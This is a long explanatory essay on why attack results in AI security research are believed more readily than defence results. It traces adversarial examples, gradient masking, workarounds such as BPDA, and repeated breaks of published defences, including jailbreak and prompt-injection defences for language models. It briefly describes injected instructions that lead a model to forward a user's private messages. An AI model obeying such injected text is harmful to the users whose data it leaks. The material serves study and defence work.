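# Why attack results are believed more readily than defence results in AI security research

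## What attack results and defence results claim

AI security research studies how an adversary can make an AI system fail or leak information, and how to prevent that. Most papers in the field report either an *attack result* or a *defence result*. An attack result is a claim, supported by a demonstration or an argument, that somebody can make a system fail or leak information. A defence result is a claim that a method prevents, detects or limits a class of attacks. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a research community that is suspicious of defence results but lenient with attack results, even when nobody has explained how the attack would work against a real system. Some researchers regard the suspicion of defence results as healthy.

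### One attack and one defence

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories, and made it misread a photograph by changing every pixel slightly. Their method asks, for each pixel, which direction of change makes the network's error larger, and then moves all the pixels by the same small amount in those directions:

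$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's parameters, $J$ the measure of error, and $\eta$ the change to add. For GoogLeNet, $\epsilon$ was 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. A person still sees a panda, but the network classifies the image as a gibbon with high confidence. The paper's explanation is that the small changes add up. In a linear unit with $n$ inputs and an average weight of size $m$, the output can shift by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$.

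The altered panda is an *adversarial example*: an input that somebody has changed, often imperceptibly, so that a model gives a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had reported the effect a year earlier, and the new method made such inputs cheap to produce. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, one type of network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. (The changes to the digits were much larger, 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The authors' justification is that the digits are nearly pure black and white, so people still read them without difficulty.)

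Eleven months later, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed a defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It trains two networks of the same design. The first learns from ordinary hard labels ("this is a 7"), and the second learns from the probabilities that the first gives to every possible label for each training image. The second network responds more smoothly to changes in its input, and the gradients that attack methods follow shrink, in the experiments by a factor of up to $10^{30}$. The success rate of attacks fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

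Someone reading both papers at the end of 2015 would probably have trusted the attack sooner, even though both teams knew their subject and gave precise numbers on the same digits. Anyone with a copy of GoogLeNet could feed it the altered panda and see the wrong label, and no later discovery could make that untrue. The defence's 0.45% covered only the attacks that its authors had run, but a user needs to know how the defence performs against other attacks. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) later showed that a slightly changed standard attack succeeded on 96.4% of images. The reader of 2015 could not have known that, so the defence's later failure can't be the whole reason for doubting it on arrival.

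### What a claim has to spell out

Neither kind of result means much without a *threat model*, the stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Papernot and colleagues assumed an attacker who wants a specific wrong label, who has access to the trained network or can build a copy by querying it, and who cannot interfere with training. Their results may not hold if any of these assumptions changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of protection is either impossible to refute or trivially false (an attacker who can rewrite the network's weights always wins). An attack must also fit the threat model of the defence it targets. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size under one measure of distance, an attack that uses a different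 measure may be useful research, but it does not break the defence.

For image classifiers the promise has a standard mathematical form, which makes the difference between the two kinds of claim visible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' :\, \mathcal{D}(x,x') < \epsilon} L\big(f(x'), y\big)\Big]$$

A model's worst-case loss on an image $x$ with label $y$ is the highest loss $L$ that the model $f$ incurs on any altered version $x'$ within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. Averaging this maximum over images measures how vulnerable the model is. An attack result presents one bad $x'$ for an image, which shows that the image's maximum loss is at least that high, while a defence result claims that the maximum is no higher than some level. Computing the maximum exactly is usually infeasible, so researchers estimate it by running attacks, which can only give lower bounds. The exception is a *certified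 defence*, which comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed.

The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of target cases, in which an attack achieves its goal. Comparing this rate across papers can be misleading. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, points out that a planted backdoor that triggers one chosen action and a sticker that merely makes a robot clumsier pose different risks, even if both succeed 80% of the time.

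What a result claims depends largely on what the attacker knows. An attacker with *white-box* access has full knowledge of a model's internals, while one with *black-box* access sees only its inputs and outputs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) calls black-box attacks the most practical kind, and gives testing against the worst case as the main reason to study white-box ones. Researchers still mostly test defences under white-box conditions, because these allow the strongest attacks and therefore, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues, the most accurate measure of a defence's robustness. Carlini and colleagues add an older argument from cryptography, Kerckhoffs' principle, under which a defender may keep a replaceable key secret but should assume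 that the attacker knows how the system works.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an *adaptive attack* as one constructed after a defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model. If the defenders then patch their method, the next adaptive attack has to take the patch into account. The opposite is a *static test set*, a fixed collection of known attacks that researchers reuse without adjusting them to the defence being tested. A defence that fails a static test is certainly bad, but passing is only weak evidence that a defence works. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) goes further and says that a test of a fixed perturbation against a fixed defence cannot support any claim about an attacker who knows the defence or can keep trying.

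A *theoretical attack* is one that researchers argue for on paper, or demonstrate in a laboratory with access they assume an attacker has, without carrying it out against a deployed system. The panda is an example. GoogLeNet did misread the picture, so calling the attack theoretical does not mean the result is doubtful. But the experiment does not show whether an outsider could get the same access to a system in use, or would bother to.

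Image classifiers supplied most of the early examples, but the same vocabulary covers other systems:

- A *jailbreak* is an input with which a user gets a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The user is the attacker, and the restrictions on the model's output are the target.
- In a *prompt injection* the user is more often the victim. Somebody hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email, and the model follows them, for example by forwarding the user's private messages to the attacker. NIST calls this the indirect form; its direct form, in which the attacker types the instructions in person, overlaps with jailbreaking.
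- *Membership inference* is an attack on privacy. The attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. If the model learned from the files of a cancer clinic, a correct "yes" gives away something about a patient.

### Four claims that sound alike

A researcher who complains, or boasts, that attack has the upper hand over defence in AI security may mean any of these:

1. Attacking an AI system is easier than defending one.
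2. An attack result is easier to believe than a defence result.
3. The field holds attack papers to a lower standard than defence papers.
4. The field publishes more attack papers than defence papers.

*Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, a 2017 essay on the blog of the cleverhans software library, is an early statement of the claim that attacking is easier, and is now mostly of historical interest. Goodfellow and Papernot, who each co-wrote one paper in the opening pair, answered the title's question with a qualified yes. One of their reasons was that a classifier has to behave well on every possible input, though in normal use it meets only a tiny fraction of them. Another was that adversarial examples are solutions to an optimisation problem that nobody could describe well enough to prove that a defence rules them out.

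Goodfellow and Papernot's main example was *gradient masking*, a property of a defended model that makes standard attacks fail to find its errors although the errors are still there. For example, a classifier might report only "airplane" instead of "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". An attacker can then no longer see how a tiny change to the image shifts the probabilities, but the model still classifies every image as it did before. The attacker can train a substitute model on the defended model's answers and find adversarial examples for the substitute, which very often fool the defended model too. They concluded that defensive distillation had been doing a version of gradient masking by accident.

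They did not think the attacker must always win. In cryptography the defender seems to have the advantage, and differential privacy (a way of training with a formal limit on what the result can reveal about any one person) holds up whatever the attacker knows. They left open whether defenders could gain a similar advantage against adversarial examples. Eight years later, NIST still found no cryptographic-style security proofs for the widely used learning algorithms, and noted that proofs of limits on what common protections can achieve had begun to appear. So the claim that attacking is easier than defending has held up fairly well, at least for the models people use.

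It does not bring the other three along with it. Take certified defences. Attacking an ordinary network needs little more than its gradient, whereas building a network with a proof attached is laborious, and the methods often scale badly to large models. Attack is the easier job. Yet a reader who can check the proof has as good a reason to believe the defence, within its stated limits, as to believe any attack, and a sound proof needs no indulgence from reviewers. Nor do attack papers dominate. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, went through the bibliographies of "systematization of knowledge" papers, or *SoK papers*, which survey and order an area of security research, and the one on certified robustness cites 162 defence papers and 19 attack papers. (A survey of defences will naturally cite defences, but that is the point: the count depends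 on where one looks.)

A result can be easy to believe even if it is hard to achieve, meets a strict standard and is rare. Suppose someone claims to have broken a respected cipher and publishes the plain text of a message that only its sender knew. Readers would be convinced within minutes, even though breaking the cipher was enormously hard, a decrypted message is about as strict a standard as one could set, and such a paper may appear only once in a decade.

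A low standard for attack papers should make a careful reader believe them less. Eykholt and colleagues say that the field evaluates attacks more loosely than defences and that, according to surveys, machine-learning practitioners are often unaware of these attacks or unconcerned about them. If both observations are right, reviewers are lenient towards attack papers while many practitioners are indifferent to the attacks. Reviewers can also be lenient towards attack papers when defence papers outnumber them. Among the papers in Zhang's sample that appeared at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, there were 0.82 attack papers for every defence paper. Reviewers could remain lenient even if defending became easy.

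There could be more attack papers than defence papers even if nothing else on the list were true. Suppose every attack had a matching defence that was no harder to build, and reviewers tested both equally well and found both equally convincing. If half of those defences stayed unpublished inside companies that see no gain in describing how they protect their products, attack papers would outnumber defence papers two to one. Zhang thinks that some of this is happening.

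There are three competing explanations for why attack results are believed more readily than defence results. The first is logical. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", since a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. The second is the track record. Later work has quickly shown that most proposed defences rest on faulty tests, so it is reasonable to doubt the next one. The third is a double standard, alleged by both Eykholt and colleagues and Zhang, in which reviewers allow attackers generous assumptions but expect near-perfection from defenders. The explanations overlap, and Eykholt and colleagues themselves attribute the reviewers' severity to the broken defences. But they have different implications for whether attack results are reliable, whether rewarding defence work more would improve security, and what would make a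 defence claim credible. The logical argument applies to attacks that really succeed under the stated conditions, not to those that succeed only because the experiment was badly run. The charge of a double standard implies that some published attacks are of that kind, or assume access that no real attacker would have. Rewarding defence work more would probably improve security if bias is what holds defence back, but if defence claims are inherently hard to verify, it might mostly produce more broken defences. On the logical view, a credible defence claim needs a proof, or has to be narrow and come with a serious attempt to refute it. Someone who goes by the track record would also want the defence to survive other people's attacks for some years, while Eykholt and colleagues would give credit to a defence that only slows an attacker down long enough for the rest of the system to respond.

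## Why one success proves an attack and no test proves a defence

The logical explanation starts from the form of the two claims. Let $f$ be the system, $A$ the set of inputs that the threat model allows an attacker to use, and $B(f,x)$ the statement that input $x$ makes $f$ fail. An attack result has the form

$$\exists x \in A : B(f,x)$$

and a defence result has the form

$$\forall x \in A : \neg B(f,x)$$

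To prove an attack, a researcher has to show only one allowed input that makes the system fail. That same input refutes the claim that the system is secure against all allowed inputs. Proving a defence means covering every allowed input, and there are usually far too many to check one by one. GoogLeNet, for example, reads pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. If an attacker may leave each value alone or move it one step up or down, a single photograph has up to $3^{150{,}528}$ versions, a number with more than 71,000 digits.

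Testing a random sample of inputs doesn't help much. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure. But attackers don't pick their inputs at random. The method behind the altered panda uses the gradient to find an image that causes a failure, so an attacker may need only seconds to find a failure that the system's owner would almost never encounter.

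Böhme (2024) points out in *Guarantees in Security* that testing supports only claims about runs that someone has observed, while security is a claim about every possible run. One of his examples is Suricata, an open-source network intrusion detector. Years of fuzzing (running the program on automatically generated inputs) missed a one-line division by zero that could have put it out of service. Someone eventually found the bug by auditing the code by hand.

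Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article on what AI safety can learn from computer security, compares security with bridge-building. A bridge engineer looks for a design $d$ that stands up ($\exists d$). A security designer looks for a design that defeats every attack $a$ an opponent could think of ($\exists d\,\forall a$), which is harder to achieve and harder to recognise once achieved. Defence results are harder to believe because success is hard to recognise, and this would be true even if defenders were brilliant. The tests of defensive distillation could still have produced the same 0.45% if the defence had been perfectly sound.

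### Herley's ratchet

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, took the asymmetry a step further, from whether a system is secure to which protective measures it needs. The argument of Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, runs as follows:

1. A system is secure if certain bad outcomes will never happen. That is a statement about the whole future.
2. A prediction without a deadline can come true, but nothing can prove it wrong. If someone predicts that a thief will guess a six-character bank password, a theft confirms the prediction, while ten quiet years leave open that the thief will come in the eleventh.
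3. So observation can show that a system is insecure, but it can never show that a system is secure.
4. Now suppose someone claims that a countermeasure $X$ is necessary for security. The only thing that could refute this is a system known to be secure without $X$.
5. No observation supplies such a system, so no observation can refute the claim, whatever $X$ is.

Herley says he used a six-character, lower-case password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. By his own argument, this does not refute the claim that such a password is insecure.

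By contrast, one successful attack on a system that has $X$ refutes the claim that $X$ is *sufficient*. An attack can therefore show that a set of defences is too weak, but nothing can show that one of them is useless. Herley calls the result a ratchet, because a new attack, whether observed or merely speculated about, can justify adding a countermeasure, but no observation can justify removing one.

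It is also easy to mistake a sufficient defence for a necessary one. Using a different password for every account is sufficient to stop a breach at one website from spreading to another, but security advice treats it as something everybody must do. Herley calculates that following this advice for 100 accounts, with a random 40-bit password for each, would require the user to remember 4,525 random bits, about as much as the first 1,362 digits of pi. Herley's lecture slides, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, identify the mistake as the logical fallacy of denying the antecedent. People who defend against an attack are safe from it, but it doesn't follow that people without the defence will fall victim to it.

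Weakening the claim that a defence $X$ is necessary does not by itself make the claim testable. Herley considers the version "without $X$, a bad outcome *can* happen" and finds it empty, since anything that $X$ doesn't rule out remains possible. "$X$ improves security" is hard to refute, because if people with and without $X$ fare equally well, a supporter of $X$ can reply that the relevant attack hasn't come yet. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats also fare equally well until a ship sinks. A testable claim names its conditions in advance, such as that people who use $X$ in specified circumstances will suffer measurably less harm. Evidence can support such a claim because the claim could turn out false.

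This asymmetry usually hurts defenders, but it is also a reason to be careful with attack results, especially theoretical ones. For example, a membership inference attack might work in a laboratory on a model trained on hospital records. That result supports the claim that the model leaks under those conditions, but readers may easily also conclude that someone will attack hospitals this way and that hospitals therefore need a countermeasure. The first conclusion is a prediction with no deadline and the second is a claim of necessity, so no number of years without an attack would count against either. If a hospital installs the countermeasure and nothing happens, its supporters can credit the countermeasure, and if nothing happens at a hospital without it, they can say that hospital has been lucky so far. Such beliefs therefore persist partly because nothing could refute them, which is not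 a reason to hold them.

Herley and van Oorschot argue in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that a demonstrated attack is interesting if people believed the system was secure, and much less so if they already believed it was insecure. An experiment that exploits a side channel (a leak through something incidental, such as how long a computation takes) doesn't show whether everyone should adopt countermeasures, or only some people, or only in some circumstances. If a paper leaves these questions open, its attack "simply insinuates defensive obligations". They give return-oriented programming as an example of a much more informative attack. Many people had assumed that a computer that keeps out malicious code will not do malicious things. Defenders had to give up this assumption when the attack showed that an intruder can string together fragments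 of the legitimate code already on the machine.

### How much a failed attack is worth

A failed attack is evidence for a defence, though not proof, and its weight depends on who made the attempt. In a memo to amateur cipher designers in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) wrote that anyone, from a clueless amateur to the best cryptographer, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break", but that it is hard to create one that nobody else can break after years of trying.

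The writer Cory Doctorow named the maxim "Schneier's Law" in 2004, but the idea is much older. In *Schneier's Law*, Schneier traces it to Charles Babbage, the designer of early mechanical computers, who remarked in 1864 that everyone even moderately familiar with deciphering is convinced he can construct a cipher nobody else could read. Babbage had once been convinced of this himself. In an extract from his autobiography, reprinted by MacTutor as *Charles Babbage and deciphering codes*, he recalls a conversation with Davies Gilbert, a president of the Royal Society, in which each man claimed to have a cipher no one could break. They discovered that they had both thought of the same cipher, and this made them more certain of it. Many years later, Babbage was explaining the cipher to a friend when he saw a possible way to break it. The friend set him a test, and Babbage solved it within about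 two days.

Schneier argues that people are wrong to treat their failure to break something they built as evidence that it is unbreakable. He does give weight to that failure when the designer is good at breaking things, so a cipher deserves attention if one of the world's best cryptographers designed it and can't break it. His own team spent over 1,000 hours attacking its cipher Twofish, and he says that Twofish's strength lies more in that analysis than in the design.

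Some invented numbers show how much the tester matters. Let $S$ be the statement that a system is secure under its stated threat model. Bayes' rule gives the probability of $S$ after a tester reports a break:

$$P(S \mid \text{break}) = \frac{P(\text{break} \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(\text{break} \mid S)\,P(S) + P(\text{break} \mid \neg S)\,P(\neg S)}$$

Replacing "break" with "no break" throughout gives the probability of $S$ after the tester has tried and failed.

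Suppose that 500 of 1,000 systems are secure and the other 500 have a flaw, so a system picked at random has a 50% chance of being secure. A weak but careful tester finds the flaw in 20% of the flawed systems and mistakenly reports a break in 1% of the secure ones, which makes 100 genuine breaks and 5 false ones. If the tester reports a break, the chance that the system is secure drops to 5 in 105, or about 5%. If the tester reports nothing, the system is one of 495 secure systems or 400 flawed ones that the tester missed, and the chance that it is secure rises only to about 55%.

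A strong tester finds 90% of the flaws and, like the weak tester, falsely reports a break in 1% of secure systems. A reported break now lowers the probability that the system is secure to about 1%, and a failure to find one raises it to about 91%. Finally, suppose the weak tester is also careless and reports a break in 10% of secure systems. Then 50 of this tester's 150 reported breaks are false, so a system reported as broken still has a 33% probability of being secure.

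| Tester | Flaws found | False breaks on secure systems | Chance of security after a break | Chance of security after no break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, careful | 20% | 1% | 5% | 55% |
| Strong, careful | 90% | 1% | 1% | 91% |
| Weak, careless | 20% | 10% | 33% | 53% |

When the tester is weak but careful, a success shifts the reader's estimate of the system's security by 45 percentage points and a failure shifts it by 5, so it is rational to give the success more weight. When the tester is strong, most of this asymmetry disappears. A strong tester's failure is much better evidence than a careless tester's success, because it multiplies the odds that the system is secure by about ten, while the careless tester's success only halves them. Anyone who believes attack results and doubts defence results as a matter of policy will wrongly treat the careless tester's success as the better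 evidence.

The 1% figure for false breaks is often realistic, because a reader with the same model and the same input can rerun the attack. The figure is less realistic if the researchers release neither, or if success depends on a judgement about whether a model's answer was harmful. How often published attacks turn out to be false or overstated is a separate, empirical question.

In theory, several weak tests can provide as much evidence as one strong test. If eleven weak but careful testers work independently and all fail to break a defence, the probability that it is secure rises to about 91%, the same as after one strong tester fails. But eleven teams that run the same static test set aren't independent, and the last ten add almost no evidence. Babbage and Gilbert made roughly this error when each took the other's confidence as support, even though they had the same cipher and had overlooked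 the same weakness.

The reader's initial confidence in the defence also matters. Arbital recommends presuming that any new security scheme is flawed until it has survived a sustained attack. If a reader initially gives a defence a 10% chance of being sound, the strong tester's failure to break it raises that probability only to about 52%. A reader who has watched many earlier defences fail will reasonably start low, so the logical and track-record explanations of the asymmetry reinforce each other.

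### Breaks outside the threat model

An attack counts against a defence only if the defence's threat model allows it. An attack that succeeds under a narrow threat model also succeeds under any wider one that contains it, because the bad input is still allowed. Conversely, a defence that holds against a wide class of attacks also holds against any narrower class within it.

This matters for research on tiny changes to pixels. Carlini and colleagues concede that the threat model is highly limited and doesn't perfectly match real threats, but they think that a network which fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions as well. For an attacker who can do everything the laboratory attacker can and more besides, this simply follows. It doesn't follow for an attacker who can put a sticker on a road sign but can't edit the pixels that a car's camera records.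 About such attackers it is a guess, though probably a good one. (Carlini and colleagues also suspect that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars, a favourite example in the literature.)

The simple form $\exists x$ also leaves out whether the attacker can find $x$. Every message encrypted with an ordinary cipher has a key that decrypts it, but the cipher counts as broken only if there is a method for finding the key with the knowledge and computing power the attacker actually has. Similarly, an experiment on adversarial examples with white-box access proves that a bad input exists and that someone who holds the network's weights can find it. An outsider could submit the same input, but the experiment doesn't show that an outsider could have found it. A further experiment, such as a successful attack through a substitute model, can show this.

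### What a proof covers

A proof can cover every input in $A$ at once, which testing can't. So in a sense, a defender with a proof could avoid the problem.

Herley and van Oorschot insist on separating deductive statements from empirical ones. A deductive statement follows with certainty from its assumptions, as Pythagoras' theorem follows from Euclid's axioms. An empirical statement is about the world, and a later observation can always overturn it. A security proof is deductive, and its subject is a mathematical model of a system. No proof can settle whether a real system fits the model, because that is an empirical question. They therefore dislike the term "provable security", since a proof can establish security only in the model and can't guarantee that nobody will come to harm. They quote the cryptographer Victor Shoup's claim that a security proof essentially rules out all shortcuts,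 including those nobody has yet imagined, and object that attackers face the real system, not the model.

One example is SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Researchers attacked a variant that already had a security proof. Real implementations react in observably different ways when something is wrong with a message, but the model used in the proof left out these differences. An attacker could extract a little information each time by sending small pieces of encrypted text and watching the reactions.

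Böhme also gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the innermost part of an operating system) with 8,700 lines of code. Its verification took 200,000 lines of proof and included a proof of confidentiality, meaning that the kernel keeps secret information where it belongs. Four years later, the Spectre attack exploited the way modern processors execute instructions early, before knowing whether they are needed. Tiny differences in timing let an attacker infer secrets that seL4 was supposed to protect, because the definition of confidentiality used in the proof didn't include execution time. In another case Böhme describes, Bognar and colleagues examined two security architectures for small embedded devices, both with proofs. They identified nine assumptions behind the proofs and exploited all nine.

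Proofs are still useful because, as Herley and van Oorschot say, a formal guarantee "concentrates doubt on the assumptions". A sceptic can focus on a short list of assumptions instead of doubting everything, and investigators can use the list to decide where to look. For example, Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a standard method by which two computers agree on a secret key, relies on a small set of well-understood assumptions. This helped researchers work out where the weakness probably lay after reports that the US National Security Agency had compromised it in practice. With a certified defence for an image classifier, the main remaining doubt is whether attackers will stay within the distance $\epsilon$ that the proof covers.

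Herley's asymmetry also applies to the assumptions in a security proof. Some assumptions state what an attacker *cannot* do, such as factor very large numbers, and if one of these is wrong, a successful attack will sooner or later expose it. But no observation will ever expose a mistaken assumption about what an attacker *can* do, such as get hold of a file of scrambled passwords. The usual demand that a defence withstand an attacker with white-box access rests on an assumption of this second kind. The assumption may well be prudent, but experience can't show whether it grants the attacker too much.

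Herley and van Oorschot regard the gap between a model and the real system as permanent. Böhme agrees that no proof can guarantee the security of a real system, but he thinks researchers can keep narrowing the gap. He wants them to look for an attack that succeeds against a system despite its proof, repair both the system and the method of proof, and then repeat the process, so in his view a good attack paper is part of building the defence.

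### Must defenders be perfect?

People in security often say that attackers need only one flaw, while defenders have to be perfect. In *The worst truism in information security*, the engineer Alex Gaynor argues that this saying is false and harmful. Taken literally, it divides systems into secure and insecure ones, and since no system of any size is free of flaws, none would be secure. Gaynor writes that experienced practitioners think more like economists. They ask what it costs to exploit a system, what skills it takes, and how much its contents are worth, because defenders win if breaking in costs more than the attacker gains.

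Measures that remove no flaws can therefore still help. A sandbox confines a program, so an attacker who takes it over needs a second flaw to get further. Storing passwords in scrambled form makes them less useful to a thief. Monitoring reverses the saying, because a single mistake can expose the attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a break-in takes ten steps and that monitoring has a 20% chance of catching each step, independently of the others. The attacker then gets through unnoticed only about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$).

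Gaynor is right about the saying, but his alternative does not get rid of the universal claim. If $V$ is the value of what the system protects, a defender in his sense asserts

$$\forall x \in A : B(f,x) \Rightarrow \mathrm{cost}(x) > V$$

that is, every attack that works costs more than it could gain. One cheap attack refutes this just as surely as one attack of any kind refutes a claim of perfect security, and nobody can test every cheap attack either. What does change is the effect of an expensive attack. If an expert needs a month to jailbreak a language model, that refutes the claim that nobody can do it, but the claim that it isn't worth anyone's while may survive. It may not survive for long, however, if the expert publishes the prompt and everyone else can copy it for nothing. Herley notes that security writers often defend the assumption that attackers *will* do whatever they *can*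 do on similar grounds, since many computer exploits cost next to nothing.

A claim about the resources an attack requires also gives testers a definite task. They can use roughly what a real attacker would and see whether they get in. If competent testers fail, that is good evidence for the claim. Gaynor warns that developers tend to overestimate how hard their protective measures are to get around, so he wants red teams (people whose job is to attack their own side's systems) to measure the difficulty instead of letting developers guess. He adds that defenders who plan for bored teenagers will be in trouble if Russian military intelligence attacks them.

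## The record of defences that were later broken

Arbital's advice to presume that a new security scheme is flawed would be sensible even if nobody had ever broken one, but researchers who work on adversarial examples have also seen many defences broken. Carlini (2024) writes in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that he has broken more than 30 published defences and a dozen or so unpublished ones, and that the work has taken up nearly a quarter of his life.

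This record gives readers a reason to distrust defence results, because good test results have been weak evidence that a defence works. Competent researchers built the defences, leading conferences accepted their papers, and the papers often reported very low attack success rates. Other researchers then broke the defences, in many cases with attacks that were already in the literature. If papers report near-zero rates almost as often for flawed defences as for sound ones, readers can't use those rates to tell the two apart. In Bayes' rule, with $S$ meaning that the defence is sound, $P(\text{near-zero rate} \mid S)$ is hardly larger than $P(\text{near-zero rate} \mid \neg S)$, so the result barely changes the probability of $S$.

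Defences have been broken in areas other than adversarial images. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also lists broken defences against backdoors, data poisoning and membership inference, as well as broken methods for making a model unlearn something.

### From ICLR 2018 to thirteen out of thirteen

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner, defined adaptive attacks and examined defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that the share of defences tested against an adaptive attack by their own developers was close to zero in 2017 and one third in 2018.

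Many defences looked strong because ordinary attacks could not get a useful gradient out of them. Suppose a defence first rounds every pixel to a coarse scale, an operation $r$, and then classifies the result. By the chain rule, the gradient that an attacker needs is

$$\nabla_x L = J_r(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_{r} L$$

where $J_r$ describes how the rounded image responds to small changes in the original. Rounding is a staircase, flat nearly everywhere, so $J_r$ is zero and the whole gradient is zero. An attack that follows the gradient stays where it is and fails, although the images that fool the model are as close by as before. Athalye and his co-authors introduced a workaround called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It runs the real defence to see how the model answers, but when it computes the gradient it replaces the awkward step with a smooth stand-in, often one that simply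 passes the image through unchanged.

New techniques like this one got past defences that had withstood weaker attacks. Nasr and colleagues cite the study, among others, as evidence that adversarial training does provide meaningful robustness. In adversarial training, developers keep generating new adversarial examples while a network is learning and train it to classify them correctly.

Two years later, nearly every new defence paper included an adaptive test, and Tramèr and colleagues asked whether this had made defences robust. They picked thirteen peer-reviewed defences from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences, each of which clearly illustrated some idea. All the papers claimed robustness against an attacker with white-box access. The team circumvented every defence and reduced its accuracy well below the published figure, in most cases to that of a baseline model.

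Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences. The original tests had mostly gone wrong in how they applied familiar ones. Some authors had run an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had set the attack to maximise a quantity that was a poor stand-in for fooling the model, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed to fool it. One defence, k-Winners Take All, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. This deliberately makes the network respond so erratically to tiny changes that its gradients become useless. No single attack strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

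The evidence for these breaks is unusually good. The team released its code and wrote to the researchers behind every defence before submitting the paper. One group did not respond, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

### Sabre and gradient masking

In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top conferences in computer security, accepted *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024), another defence for image classifiers. It proposed filtering adversarial noise out of an input and reconstructing the input before the model classifies it. Carlini thought the paper's own figures were enough to show that the tests had gone wrong.

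One figure gave more than 60% accuracy on MNIST digits when an attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). No classifier can do that, because every pixel value lies within 0.5 of mid-grey. The attacker can therefore turn every digit into the same grey square, and a model will then name the right digit only about 10% of the time. Another figure gave 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack. Diallo and Patras explained the rise by saying that their defence removes noise from the inputs. Carlini replied that if that were true, leaving the image alone would be a stronger attack than the one they had used.

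Later that year, in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), Carlini showed a recording of the defence paper's code running on CIFAR-10 photographs. The model classified 92% of them correctly without an attack. Under the paper's own attack, its accuracy on the subset he tested rose to 100%. The attack should follow the gradient in the direction that increases the model's error. If accuracy rises instead, the gradient is pointing the attack away from the errors, and the test is measuring gradient masking. Carlini changed one character to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

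Carlini's written account and his technical paper, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), both give an accuracy of 0%, which he reached by changing one line of the code that Diallo and Patras first released. The attack in that code used a BPDA stand-in for a step that did not need one, and he removed it. Diallo and Patras replied that the release had been incomplete and published new code with an extra component that included a rounding step. The attack had no stand-in for the rounding step, which required one, and Carlini broke the defence by adding it. In late May Diallo and Patras supplied a further patch of about 300 lines, and he broke that version by disabling a single line.

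All of this is Carlini's side of the exchange. He says the authors replied that the extra component was not fundamental to their method and that they had no room to describe it in a conference paper. He objects that if the defence needs the component, the paper should have described it, and if the defence doesn't need it, adding it can't have made an insecure method secure.

The same conference had accepted a paper with an even stranger result the year before. One of its graphs shows attackers succeeding only about 30% of the time when they may change each pixel by up to 2.5, again on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 1 already lets an attacker replace any image with any other, so a working attack should succeed almost every time. Readers who trusted these two defences because a top conference had accepted them would have been wrong.

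### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* was published in October 2025 by Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They argue that people working on language models had overlooked what image researchers learned. Most researchers tested their defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections on static test sets, or with generic attacks that used little computing power. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the testing done in adversarial machine learning a decade earlier.

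"The Attacker Moves Second" tested twelve recent defences, covering a wide range of techniques, against four kinds of attack. Gradient methods adapt older image attacks to text. In reinforcement learning, a language model proposes attacks and learns from their scores. In evolutionary search, a language model varies the most promising attempts and the procedure keeps the best results. The fourth kind came from people, more than 500 of whom entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. The researchers attacked each defence with the methods they expected to work best against it.

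The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero:

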